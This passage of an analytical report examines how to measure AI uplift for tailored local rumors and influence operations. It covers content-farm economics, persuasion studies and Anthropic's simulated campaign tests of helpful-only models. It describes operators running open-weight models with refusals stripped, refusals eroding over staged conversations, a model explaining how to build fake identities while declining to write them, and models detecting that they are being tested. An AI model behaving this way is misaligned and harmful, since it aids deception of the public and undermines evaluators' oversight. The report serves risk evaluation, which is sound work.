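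Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemned the experiment as unethical but defended transparent field research. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must tell participants about even low risks.

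The experiment upset a community, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. A secret test of a false rumor would be even harder to defend, because researchers can contact the users who replied to an account but can't find everyone who later heard the claim from a friend.

### Testing without starting a rumor

Testers usually protect participants by obtaining consent and by debriefing them, or telling them at the end what was false. Consent makes the study somewhat less realistic because people who know they are in a study about news read more suspiciously. Debriefing does not always work. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on a test of judgment and then told them that the scores were invented. Many still rated their ability in line with the false score. A fuller explanation, which warned them that such impressions tend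 to persist, worked much better. Testers should therefore give the fuller explanation and ask about the claim again a week or two later.

Another option is a retired rumor, a real one that fact-checkers debunked long ago. Mosleh and colleagues used false headlines from 2016 to 2018, many of which they had chosen because they did not seem dated. Using a retired rumor adds no new falsehood, but it rarely concerns a current grievance, and some participants will have seen it before. Prior exposure is hard to correct for because the evidence on its effect conflicts. Mosleh and colleagues cite an experiment in which familiarity made people less willing to share a story, while *Why do people spread false information online?* found that people who thought they had already seen a story were more willing to share it.

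Setting the story in an invented place protects real towns, but nobody has a stake in it. Acerbi thought this lack of personal relevance might explain why people shared so few of the stories. It is an especially serious drawback in a study of tailoring, because the audience's stake is what the study tests. A harmless false claim, for example about the age of Marlbeck's town clock, could circulate among real residents with little risk. Researchers could use it to learn who talks to whom, but it would arouse none of the fear or hostility that helps some rumors spread.

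*Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022) recorded sharing intentions instead of real shares, partly because observing real shares could have meant adding to the misinformation.

A closed network would avoid some of these compromises. Testers could recruit 1,000 Marlbeck residents who already know one another and tell them that some posts will be false. They would use a private feed in which a share reaches only other participants. Because each share would have real recipients, the testers could count how many new people each reader passed a text to, which is m in the branching model. Participants could still repeat a claim to people outside the study, so the first trials should use harmless claims, along with true but little-known facts about the ward.

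## What a model adds to a human content farm

If a model's false item about the maternity ward spread in a Marlbeck trial, that would not show that the model made a difference, because someone might have written an equally good item without it. To measure uplift, testers have to compare actors of the same kind, with the same goal, time and budget, and give only some of them a model. Published studies of propaganda mostly make other comparisons. They suggest that models can write about as persuasively as propagandists at much lower cost, but they provide little evidence about rumors tailored to a particular town.

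### What an uplift test compares

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three conditions: people working without a model but with their usual tools, such as search engines; the model working alone; and people working with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people add anything or merely pass on its output. They express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

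A ratio of 1 means no gain. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability.

A ratio can make a tiny effect on belief look alarming. Suppose a text written without a model raises belief in a claim by 0.1 percentage points and one written with a model raises it by 0.5. U is then 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a safety concern, but only 4 more readers per 1,000 believe the claim. So testers should report the difference as well as the ratio.

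It is also hard to stop the comparison group from using a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a developer may update the model halfway through the study. If a third of the comparison group secretly uses a chatbot and benefits as much as the group that was given the model, the measured difference will be a third too small.

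### Who would write the rumor otherwise

The result also depends on how skilled the writers are. Suppose three people each spend an afternoon writing a false item about the ward without a model, then another afternoon writing a similar item with one. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each text adds to belief among Marlbeck residents. The model working alone also adds 2.0 points.

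| Writer | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker who has never heard of Marlbeck | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Professional propagandist abroad | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Marlbeck resident | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The same model quadruples one person's effect but adds nothing to another's. A tester who recruited only crowd workers would therefore overstate what the model offers an influence operation that already employs professionals, and one who recruited only residents would miss what it offers a foreign content farm.

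Many studies, including those by Spitale and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, use whichever human writers were easiest to find, so they don't show how a model would compare with a professional or a resident.

### How content farms work

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collects press reports about pay and quotas at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American social media accounts around the 2016 US election. In 2014 the agency had about 600 employees and an estimated budget of $10 million. Staff who managed Twitter accounts had to post five or six times an hour, and job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offered roughly $3 to $10 an hour in 2022 prices. In 2022 a group that appears to be linked to the agency expected workers to write 200 comments per shift and paid them less than $3 an hour.

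The agency researched its audience. The US indictment of February 2018 alleges that the agency's staff tracked the size and engagement of American political groups online, and that two employees toured the United States in 2014 to gather intelligence. It also alleges that an American activist advised them to focus on "purple states", where either party could win.

In 2016, young people in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, ran more than 100 websites about American politics, mostly to earn advertising money. They copied or reworked articles from American sites. Some told BuzzFeed News that they had tried left-leaning and pro-Bernie Sanders stories, but that nothing drew as much traffic as pro-Donald Trump stories. They could find a popular grievance by trial and error, without knowing much about American voters.

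Recent pages aimed at Britain seem to work similarly. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka, more than 90% of which carried content about migration to the UK. Some occasionally posted in favor of immigration, and one had belonged to a Mexican church before it switched to anti-migrant content. The man behind the network sold training in making money from Facebook. He taught students that political subjects go viral fastest, and showed them how to use ChatGPT to find trending news topics and write about them. On the day of a large anti-migrant rally in London, he asked the managers of his "UK pages" to report their reach. According to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*, he told students to combine advertisements, subscriptions and Meta's performance bonuses.

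Other operators also change subject to suit the market, and grievances are one of several ways they attract an audience. The Morning Telegraph, summarizing a BBC investigation, reports that many accounts had covered unrelated themes, including US politics, before they switched to anti-immigration stories to increase engagement and income. PoliticsHome describes a Facebook group that began in March 2026 as a fan page for the British politician Rupert Lowe. Six weeks later, with more than 4,000 members, it became "Downloader Codes 2026". Some similar groups, along with fan groups for a television program about farming, turned into sales pages for Amazon Firesticks.

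Money does not always fully explain why content farms operate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* (2024) identifies six pages run from Nigeria that also pushed an anti-Ukraine message, which experts considered typical of Russian influence operations. Content farms target Americans too. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) traces more than 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites posing as American news outlets to a network linked to Cambodia.

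These cases suggest that a farm can learn what a country is angry about from the platform's engagement figures. A model that suggests topics may save some time, but it isn't essential. However, the grievances in these cases are national. An operator could hardly discover a grievance about Marlbeck's maternity ward by watching which posts go viral across Britain, so a model with good local information might help more when the target is a town than when it is a country.

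The clearest candidate for a large uplift is an operator who doesn't know the audience's language. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a devout Muslim in Pakistan who earned about $1,500 a month from one page of AI-generated anti-Muslim videos for British viewers. He said he did not speak proper English and did not understand the posts, according to The Siasat Daily's *Pakistani Muslim earns millions of views spreading anti-Islam hate in UK*. Without AI, he could still have copied other people's posts, as the operators in Veles did, so his uplift ratio is finite. A fair test therefore has to let the group without a model copy and paste.

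### Machine-written and human-written propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with propaganda written by professionals. They took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably backed by Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three new versions of each. Its prompt stated the article's main point in a sentence or two and included three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main points, some of which were false or debatable. Each person gave an opinion on four of the subjects without reading anything, and on the other two after reading an article on each.

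| What people read | Agreed with the main point | Gain over no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, after a person improved the instructions | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, improved instructions and best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

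GPT-3's unedited articles did slightly worse than the originals. After a person either removed the two articles that didn't make the intended point or improved the instructions, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Both changes took little work. The first required reading 18 articles, and the second required replacing the excerpt with a clear statement of the intended point and correcting the English in the examples.

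The 52.7% figure needs more caution because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best-performing of three articles, and an article can rank first partly by luck. A propagandist would have to test drafts on readers or guess which was best. The human side had no such advantage, since nobody chose the best of three human articles on each subject.

The experiment shows that even a model from 2020 could write nearly as persuasively as some working propagandists, at least when it had their work to imitate. It doesn't measure how much a model would help those propagandists, because none of them used one. The original propaganda may also have been easy to match, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy and it contained typing and grammatical errors. Its subjects, such as drone strikes and sanctions on Syria, were far from most readers' daily lives, so people may have had few firm opinions about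 them, whereas residents of Marlbeck would know much more about their own hospital.

Newer models have been compared with a different kind of professional work, campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports two experiments from August and November 2025, with 19,145 American participants and seven models. In the August experiment, some participants watched a real 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement in favor of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the subject with one of four chatbots or watched an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. The least persuasive chatbot, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8 points.

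The evidence on the other issue, the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The adjusted result was 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The November experiment had no advertisement. Only four of the seven models were therefore compared with human work in the same experiment, and on only one issue.

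The chatbots also had much more opportunity to persuade than an advertisement does. A typical conversation included 614 words from the model, whereas a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150, and people could raise objections and get answers. The result is good evidence that talking to a chatbot can change more minds than watching an advertisement. It doesn't show that a model would write a better post than a campaign professional, and a content farm mostly publishes posts, images and videos.

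Uplift tests should let participants write their own instructions, because a skilled operator and a careless one could get very different results from the same model. In the November experiment, GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points when researchers simply told it to persuade, and by 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. The instruction to use information appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive.

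### What happened when real operations adopted models

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Its thousands of other articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine.

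Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word from a few partisan outlets. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the copied wording disappeared and some articles included the model's notes about its instructions. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier period.

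The model probably contributed to the increase in ways other than writing quickly, since copying an article takes less work than rewriting one. It could give a mainstream article the slant the operators wanted and translate Russian articles into English, so the operators had far more material to choose from. Leaked notes show that it also scored articles for importance, presumably to help decide which to use. The average article mixed more topics than before, and crime and guns became more prominent, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted this change or whether it came with the new sources.

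The researchers also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. The two sets were about equally persuasive, and people found the site equally credible. But the earlier articles were copied from other outlets, so the survey compared the model's rewriting with those outlets' journalism, not with what DC Weekly's own staff could have written. The study also looked at only one site before and after the change, so something else, such as a larger budget, may have contributed to the rise in output.

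Storm-1516, another pro-Russian operation, produced articles this way on a larger scale. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,646 French articles that it published on 84 imitation news sites between December 2024 and December 2025. On 50 of the sites, they found stray model output, such as English phrases or comments on its instructions. One published article ended with a ten-point checklist in which the model confirmed that it had rewritten the source in French, removed mentions of other media, condemned President Macron and spoken well of President Putin.

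The software flagged such fragments in 238 articles, or 9% of the total. Icard and colleagues didn't check these results against human labels, so the true share may differ. Still, an attentive editor would have removed a ten-point checklist, so at least some of the articles seem to have been published unread. Nearly 10% of the articles also shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample of mainstream French journalism. The operation thus often failed to vary its wording, though Goldstein and colleagues had expected models to make propaganda harder to detect that way.

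The tailoring was crude as well. An article about thefts of expensive bicycles accused Macron's government of deepening an economic crisis by ignoring them. The checklist's instructions would suit almost any French story, and none concerns a particular town. The articles were vaguer and more negative than the mainstream ones and quoted fewer people, but this comparison mixes the effect of using a model with the effect of writing propaganda. Separating the two would require a comparison with French propaganda written by people.

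Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which reviews several known operations, likewise concludes that AI has made them faster and larger but that their content is still low quality. That may reflect what the operators want more than what models can do. An operator who only needs articles to fill out a fake news site has little reason to pay for better ones.

### What a usable post costs

Musser's cost model estimates when a language model saves an operator money. A person who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour produces each post at a cost of w/L. With a model, the same person reads drafts and discards the bad ones. The model is cheaper when

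(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

Here α is how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post, IC is the cost of generating one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable as is or after a light edit. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts that the operator pays for but discards.

A hypothetical worker who earns $6 an hour and writes 12 posts an hour produces each post for $0.50. With a model, the worker instead reviews 60 drafts an hour. Each draft costs $0.10 to review and $0.01 to generate, for a total of $0.11, whether or not it is usable.

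| Drafts discarded | Cost per usable post with the model | Saving compared with $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.14 | $0.36 |
| 50% | $0.22 | $0.28 |
| 78% | $0.50 | none |
| 90% | $1.10 | a loss of $0.60 |

The model pays for itself even if the worker throws away three drafts in four. Musser reached a similar result by trying 10,000 combinations of plausible values. On average, a model broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

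Most of the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from α. Musser assumed values between 2 and 10 based on studies of programmers using AI, because nobody had measured it for propagandists. The price of running a model hardly matters, since wages make up most of the cost.

If the posts must be tailored to Marlbeck, the worker has to check each draft for mistakes that residents would notice. That slows the work to 24 drafts an hour, and only 30% pass, so each usable post costs ($0.25 + $0.01) / 0.3, or about $0.87. A resident who could write 12 posts an hour without the model, for the same wage, would cost only $0.50 per post. A foreign worker who had to look everything up and wrote four an hour would cost $1.50 per post, so the model would still save money. As with persuasion, the uplift depends on who would otherwise do the work.

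An operator who skips the review saves much more. Musser estimated that generating a short post automatically costs between $0.0006 and $0.024, compared with an average of $0.44 for a person to write one. The leftover instructions on Storm-1516's sites suggest that its operators sometimes skipped the review.

Musser's model also predicts that monitoring by AI companies will deter few operators while good open-weight models are available. Suppose 75% of drafts from a monitored model are usable, compared with 70% from an open-weight model. Monitoring could then add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts before the operator would switch to the open-weight model. Storm-1516 seems to fit this prediction. Insikt Group, a threat research team, attributed Storm-1516's articles to versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the operators ran themselves, with the refusals removed. Models tend to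 change AI-written text less than human text, so Icard and colleagues tested this attribution by having seven models rewrite the articles. The results were consistent with Llama 3 but pointed at least as strongly to models from Mistral, which also publishes open-weight models.

The cost model leaves out the expense of creating and maintaining fake accounts. Musser notes that this may exceed the cost of writing the posts, in which case even free text would lower the total cost only slightly. The wage figures come almost entirely from reports on Russian operations. The cost model also ignores quality. A language model may fix a foreign operator's grammar, but it may also make mistakes about the town that a resident would not.

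### The missing trial

No published randomized trial appears to have measured how much a model helps people tailor rumors to a local population. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern chemical, biological or similar weapons, and one concerns cybersecurity. Several were very small, including one with 24 participants. *Sword and Shield* (2025), which is closer to the subject, describes a group exercise in which people playing "Disinformers" used a chatbot to write disinformation and plan how to advance their agenda. The exercise shows how people might use a model, but not how much better they do with one than without.

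A trial would randomly give some writers a model and measure how much their texts change readers' beliefs. Recruiting enough writers matters as much as recruiting enough readers, because writers differ in skill. Assume, as in the earlier plausibility example, that the true effects of texts have a standard deviation of 2 points and individual answers have one of 30. If 100 people read each writer's text, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point uplift requires

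n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2² + 30²/100) / 1² ≈ 204 writers

in each group, and about 41,000 readers in all. Testing crowd workers, professionals and residents separately would triple those numbers.

Researchers disagree about whether a trial should guard more against missing a real effect or reporting a false one. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a stricter significance level for claiming a new effect, 0.5% rather than the usual 5%. Meeting both standards would take about 515 writers in each group. If a trial can't include that many, the first standard seems more suitable for an early warning, provided that a larger study follows before anyone treats the result as settled.

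Testers would not need anyone to write a false rumor. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using harmless substitute tasks and showing that success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. For example, writers could promote true but little-known facts about Marlbeck's ward. This would test whether a model helps an outsider find the town's grievance and write about it convincingly, but not whether it helps anyone invent a falsehood.

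By the time such a trial ended, developers would probably have released better models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, but there are no earlier trials for local rumors.

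## Tests of whole influence campaigns on simulated social networks

To make Marlbeck believe a false story about its maternity ward, a propagandist has to write good posts, open accounts, decide what each one posts, notice which posts get answers, and replace the accounts that a platform closes. A language model may be able to do this work if it runs as an agent, meaning that it uses software tools over many steps without waiting for new instructions. Anthropic therefore tests its models on entire influence operations, using simulated social networks so that the test deceives nobody. By September 2026 its strongest model was scoring close to the maximum, which is good evidence that it can handle the operational side of a campaign but weak evidence that its messages would suit a real town.

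### Why test a whole campaign

A test of single texts leaves out most of an operation's work. Musser's cost estimates, for example, left out the fake accounts. If a model can also manage them, it could save an operator far more than those estimates suggest.

A campaign also gives the model feedback. An agent that can see replies and engagement figures could find a grievance by trial and error, as the website owners in Veles did. It might start out knowing nothing about Marlbeck and still settle on the maternity ward. A test that only asks the model what Marlbeck is worried about would not measure this ability.

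Success at each separate step doesn't guarantee success overall, either. Suppose a campaign has ten steps, and a model completes each one 90% of the time. If one failure ruins the campaign, and failures are independent, the model finishes

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of its campaigns. A model that notices its failures and tries again would do much better. Only a test that lets the model run into trouble can show whether it recovers.

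### How the simulation works

Anthropic introduced its test in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of partners that April. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The tested model gets a goal from an imaginary operator, along with tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking results on several invented platforms. It then runs a campaign over several simulated weeks.

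In the simulation, platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, and other users object to the model's posts. Without these obstacles, the test would mostly measure how much text a model can produce, which is already known to be a lot.

Language models play the social media users targeted by the campaign. In Anthropic's test, Claude plays them. Simulated users can't be harmed, and testers can reset them and start again. Anthropic now runs two scenarios at three levels of difficulty, eight times each, for a total of 48 campaigns for each model tested.

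Afterwards, Anthropic scores the campaign against a rubric, or list of criteria. It tests a helpful-only variant, since the released model would refuse.

In one scenario, the operator wants to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate through astroturfing, which makes a coordinated campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. In the other, the operator wants to divide a country by inflaming its existing social and political differences.

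### Scores from April to September 2026

The first version of the rubric had 70 criteria for each scenario. The table shows the average percentage that each helpful-only variant met.

| Model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 42.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4 | 33.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8 | 34.0 |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria in the voter suppression scenario and 29 or 30 in the polarization scenario. Anthropic judged that the model still needed "substantial human direction for most operational steps" and could not by itself manage networks of fake personas, coordinate their posts or deceive people on a large scale. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was being lenient toward its own product.

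Anthropic revised the test in the summer for Claude Opus 5. The new version had more realistic simulated platforms. For instance, accounts were harder to open, and the model could read replies to its posts. In some runs, the operator changed the campaign's goal partway through. The difficulty levels now varied the size of the operation (how many personas it used, on which platforms and for how long) instead of how strongly the platforms resisted. Anthropic also rewrote the rubric to make scoring more consistent, and ran the test eight times at each level instead of three.

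The next table gives the median score, out of 32, at the highest level. The figures for Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026, which covers that model and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.1.

| Model (helpful-only) | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
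| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The two tables can't be joined into one trend, because the platforms, tasks and criteria all changed and no model appears in both. The polarization scores of 42% in April and 89% (28.5 out of 32) in September are therefore not comparable. The relative difficulty of the scenarios also changed. All three models in the April table did worse on polarization, but three of the five in the September table did better on it.

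In the second table, Mythos 5.1 is clearly ahead on voter suppression, by 5.5 points. Its lead over Opus 5 on polarization is only 2.5 points, and a median of eight runs is a rough measure. If eight runs scored 20, 23, 25, 26, 26, 28, 30 and 31, the median would be 26, but a 93% confidence interval for the true median would run from the second-lowest score to the second-highest, 23 to 30. The real runs may have varied less, but readers can't tell because Anthropic reports only the medians in its tables.

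A helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September scores don't cover its latest model.

### The polarization scenario

Of Anthropic's published tests of influence campaigns, the polarization scenario comes closest to measuring whether a model can tailor rumors to a population. The operator tells the model to find "demographic fault lines" and inflame them with emotional messages that fit each group's culture. The model has to choose the subject itself, whereas in compliance tests such as InfoOpsBench the tester supplies the claim.

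Demographic divisions, such as those between young and old or between religious groups, may last for decades, however, while a grievance such as the ward closure can appear in a week. A model could do well in this scenario by relying on what it learned in training about a country's old divisions. To test whether a model can identify current grievances, the simulation would need to include one that arose after the model's training cutoff and that the model could discover only by reading the simulated residents' posts.

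The messages also don't have to be false, since a campaign can divide people with true stories, selective ones or insults. A high score therefore shows some ability to run a divisive campaign, but not how well the model invents rumors.

The bigger difficulty is that a single score covers everything the model did. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of the 32 points were for fitting messages to their audience and the other 28 were for managing accounts, keeping to a schedule and recovering from bans. A model could then send every group the same message and still score 28, almost matching Mythos 5.1's 28.5. If half the points were for tailoring, 28.5 would be strong evidence that the model could do it. Publishing separate subtotals for tailoring and operations would show how much of the score came from each, without helping would-be propagandists.

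Mythos 5's results show why those subtotals would be useful. It beat Opus 4.8 by 3 points on voter suppression but scored half a point lower on polarization. This could be chance, or skill at running accounts may have been improving faster than skill at finding and exploiting divisions, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about tailored rumors.

### When the same model plays the audience

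In this test, Claude both writes the messages and simulates the people who read them. If the messages rest on a mistaken assumption about a population, the simulated readers may well reflect the same mistake.

If the model that wrongly ranked food and energy prices as Marlbeck's biggest worry ran a campaign in a simulated Marlbeck where it also played the residents, it would post about prices. The simulated residents would respond angrily and share the posts, because the model assumes that people in such towns are worried about prices. The campaign would get high marks for cultural fit, even though people in the real Marlbeck would scroll past the posts and go on talking about the ward.

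Using another developer's model for the audience would help somewhat, but models trained on similar text may share the same stereotypes. Simulated people also tend to vary too little, so they could respond far more uniformly to a tailored message than real people do.

A simulated result could also be too low, since simulated readers may reject a rumor that a worried person would accept. So we can't correct the result by assuming it is always too high.

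Simulated targets are also poor at showing whether an effect lasts. A person may believe a rumor, hear from a nurse the next day that it is false, and a month later remember only a vague distrust of the hospital, whereas a simulated user's belief lasts as long as the software keeps it in the record. A campaign of several simulated weeks is therefore a useful test of whether the model can keep working for that long, but we learn very little from it about people's memories.

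A tested model may also recognize that the network is fake. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a different Anthropic test, an automated audit of model behavior. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. They found good evidence of this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the models' behavior changed, or in which direction. In an influence test, a model might run a bolder campaign because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or hold back because it suspects a test of dangerous abilities.

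A simulation could test tailoring properly by using the crossed design from the persuasion experiments. Testers would create two simulated towns that differ only in their main worry, which is the ward in one and flood defenses in the other. They would take these worries from dated surveys of real people and not tell the tested model which town has which. If 70% of the model's posts in the first town concerned the ward, but only 10% in the second did, the model would clearly be responding to what it found. If the two percentages were about equal, it would be following a stereotype, however well the campaign scored.

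To establish that the posts work on people, testers using this design would still have to compare the simulated residents' responses with those of real residents, as they would with plausibility ratings.

### Two tiers and an inconclusive result

Anthropic compares its results with two thresholds for harmful manipulation. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgment. The thresholds come from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company complies with AI laws in Europe and California.

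- Tier 1: the model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several skilled actors.
- Tier 2: the model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit people's trust on its own, and to change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing.

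Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0, and Anthropic had judged it well below the level needed to run an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5, within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. But Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the scores were near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Mythos 5.1 had only 2.5 and 3.5 points left to gain. A much better model might score 30, only a few points more, so the test can't measure the full extent of such a model's ability. The revised test became saturated in less than three months.

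Saturation alone is a poor reason to doubt that a model has crossed a threshold. A thermometer that only goes up to 40°C can still show that a patient has a fever. A near-perfect score leaves the question open only if the test is easier than running a real operation, so that a model could get full marks and still fail at the real task. That is quite likely here, because a simulation can only roughly imitate the detection methods of real platforms. But this objection is about the test's difficulty, and it would apply whatever the model scored.

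The objection about simulated targets is stronger, because Tier 2 requires several abilities at once, and some of them, such as winning a person's trust, depend on how people respond. A low score rules out Tier 2, since a model that can't keep a set of accounts running has failed one requirement. A high score shows only that the model meets the operational requirement, so the test could never show that a model had reached Tier 2. Once the strongest model scored near the top, the test could no longer rule out Tier 2 for that model either.

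This reasoning justifies Anthropic's conclusion, but the result isn't reassuring. The tests on humans that would settle the matter take months to design and run, and developers now release new models every few weeks. Anthropic said it was improving its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test. A more cautious rule would treat a model with inconclusive results as if it had reached the threshold until someone shows otherwise.

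The exact threshold is also unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card, asks what higher score on Anthropic's biological tests would have crossed the company's threshold. The same question applies to manipulation. On polarization, 26.0 was well below and 28.5 was in range, so the boundary seems to fall between those scores, unless Anthropic relied mainly on the other scenario or on reading the campaigns. A developer that states the boundary before the test has less freedom to interpret an awkward score afterwards.

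The 10% limit on human oversight is also hard to apply. Suppose a campaign about Marlbeck involves 200 decisions, and a person makes only one, choosing the maternity ward as the subject. Human oversight is then 0.5% by count, but that decision may be what makes the campaign work. For local rumors, testers would need to record which decisions people make, as well as how many.

### What the released models refuse

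Anthropic reported that the fully trained versions of these models refused to take part. In April their completion rate was near 0% because they generally declined from the start, and the later models refused both scenarios. This suggests that Claude would generally refuse a user who openly asked it to run a covert campaign.

An operator is unlikely to be so open. Many parts of a campaign look innocent on their own, such as writing a neighborhood post or summarizing what people in a town are saying. Results can also differ when a request comes in stages. In Anthropic's tests on election misuse, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.67% of the time when asked for something harmful in a single message. In longer conversations, where simulated users gradually pushed for more, Anthropic judged its behavior appropriate 90% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points.

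The scenarios in those conversations included targeting voters by their psychology and packaging invented election claims to go viral. In one conversation, a user asked several times for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept refusing to write the list but described how someone could construct one. A test that counted only refusals would have scored this as a success, although Anthropic acknowledged that the description could make the task easier.

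Agents that operate a computer have a similar weakness. In a set of 112 harmful tasks, including the distribution of harmful content, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% (all but about 16), while Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the rates for real users may be better. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about influence operations, so newer models are not always more cautious.

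A full test of propensity would therefore give the released model the same campaign in pieces, without stating the purpose, and measure how much of it the model completes. The near-zero rate for the whole campaign is probably the lowest any such test would find.

### How others treat the risk

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. It said it would instead deal with the problem through rules against political misuse and investigations of how people use its products.

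A campaign's success depends heavily on its accounts, audience and timing. No test before release can reproduce these, but a developer can observe real operators on its own service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Mythos and Fable models. Operators evidently use models that can't yet run a whole campaign by themselves.

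However, monitoring detects an operation only after it has begun, and it detects nothing when operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, as Storm-1516 appears to have done. Testing a model before release at least gives some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up with it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy's critical capability levels, the points at which it believes a model could cause severe harm without further protection. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. This threshold is based on effects on people, whereas much of Anthropic's threshold is based on how much of the work a model can automate.

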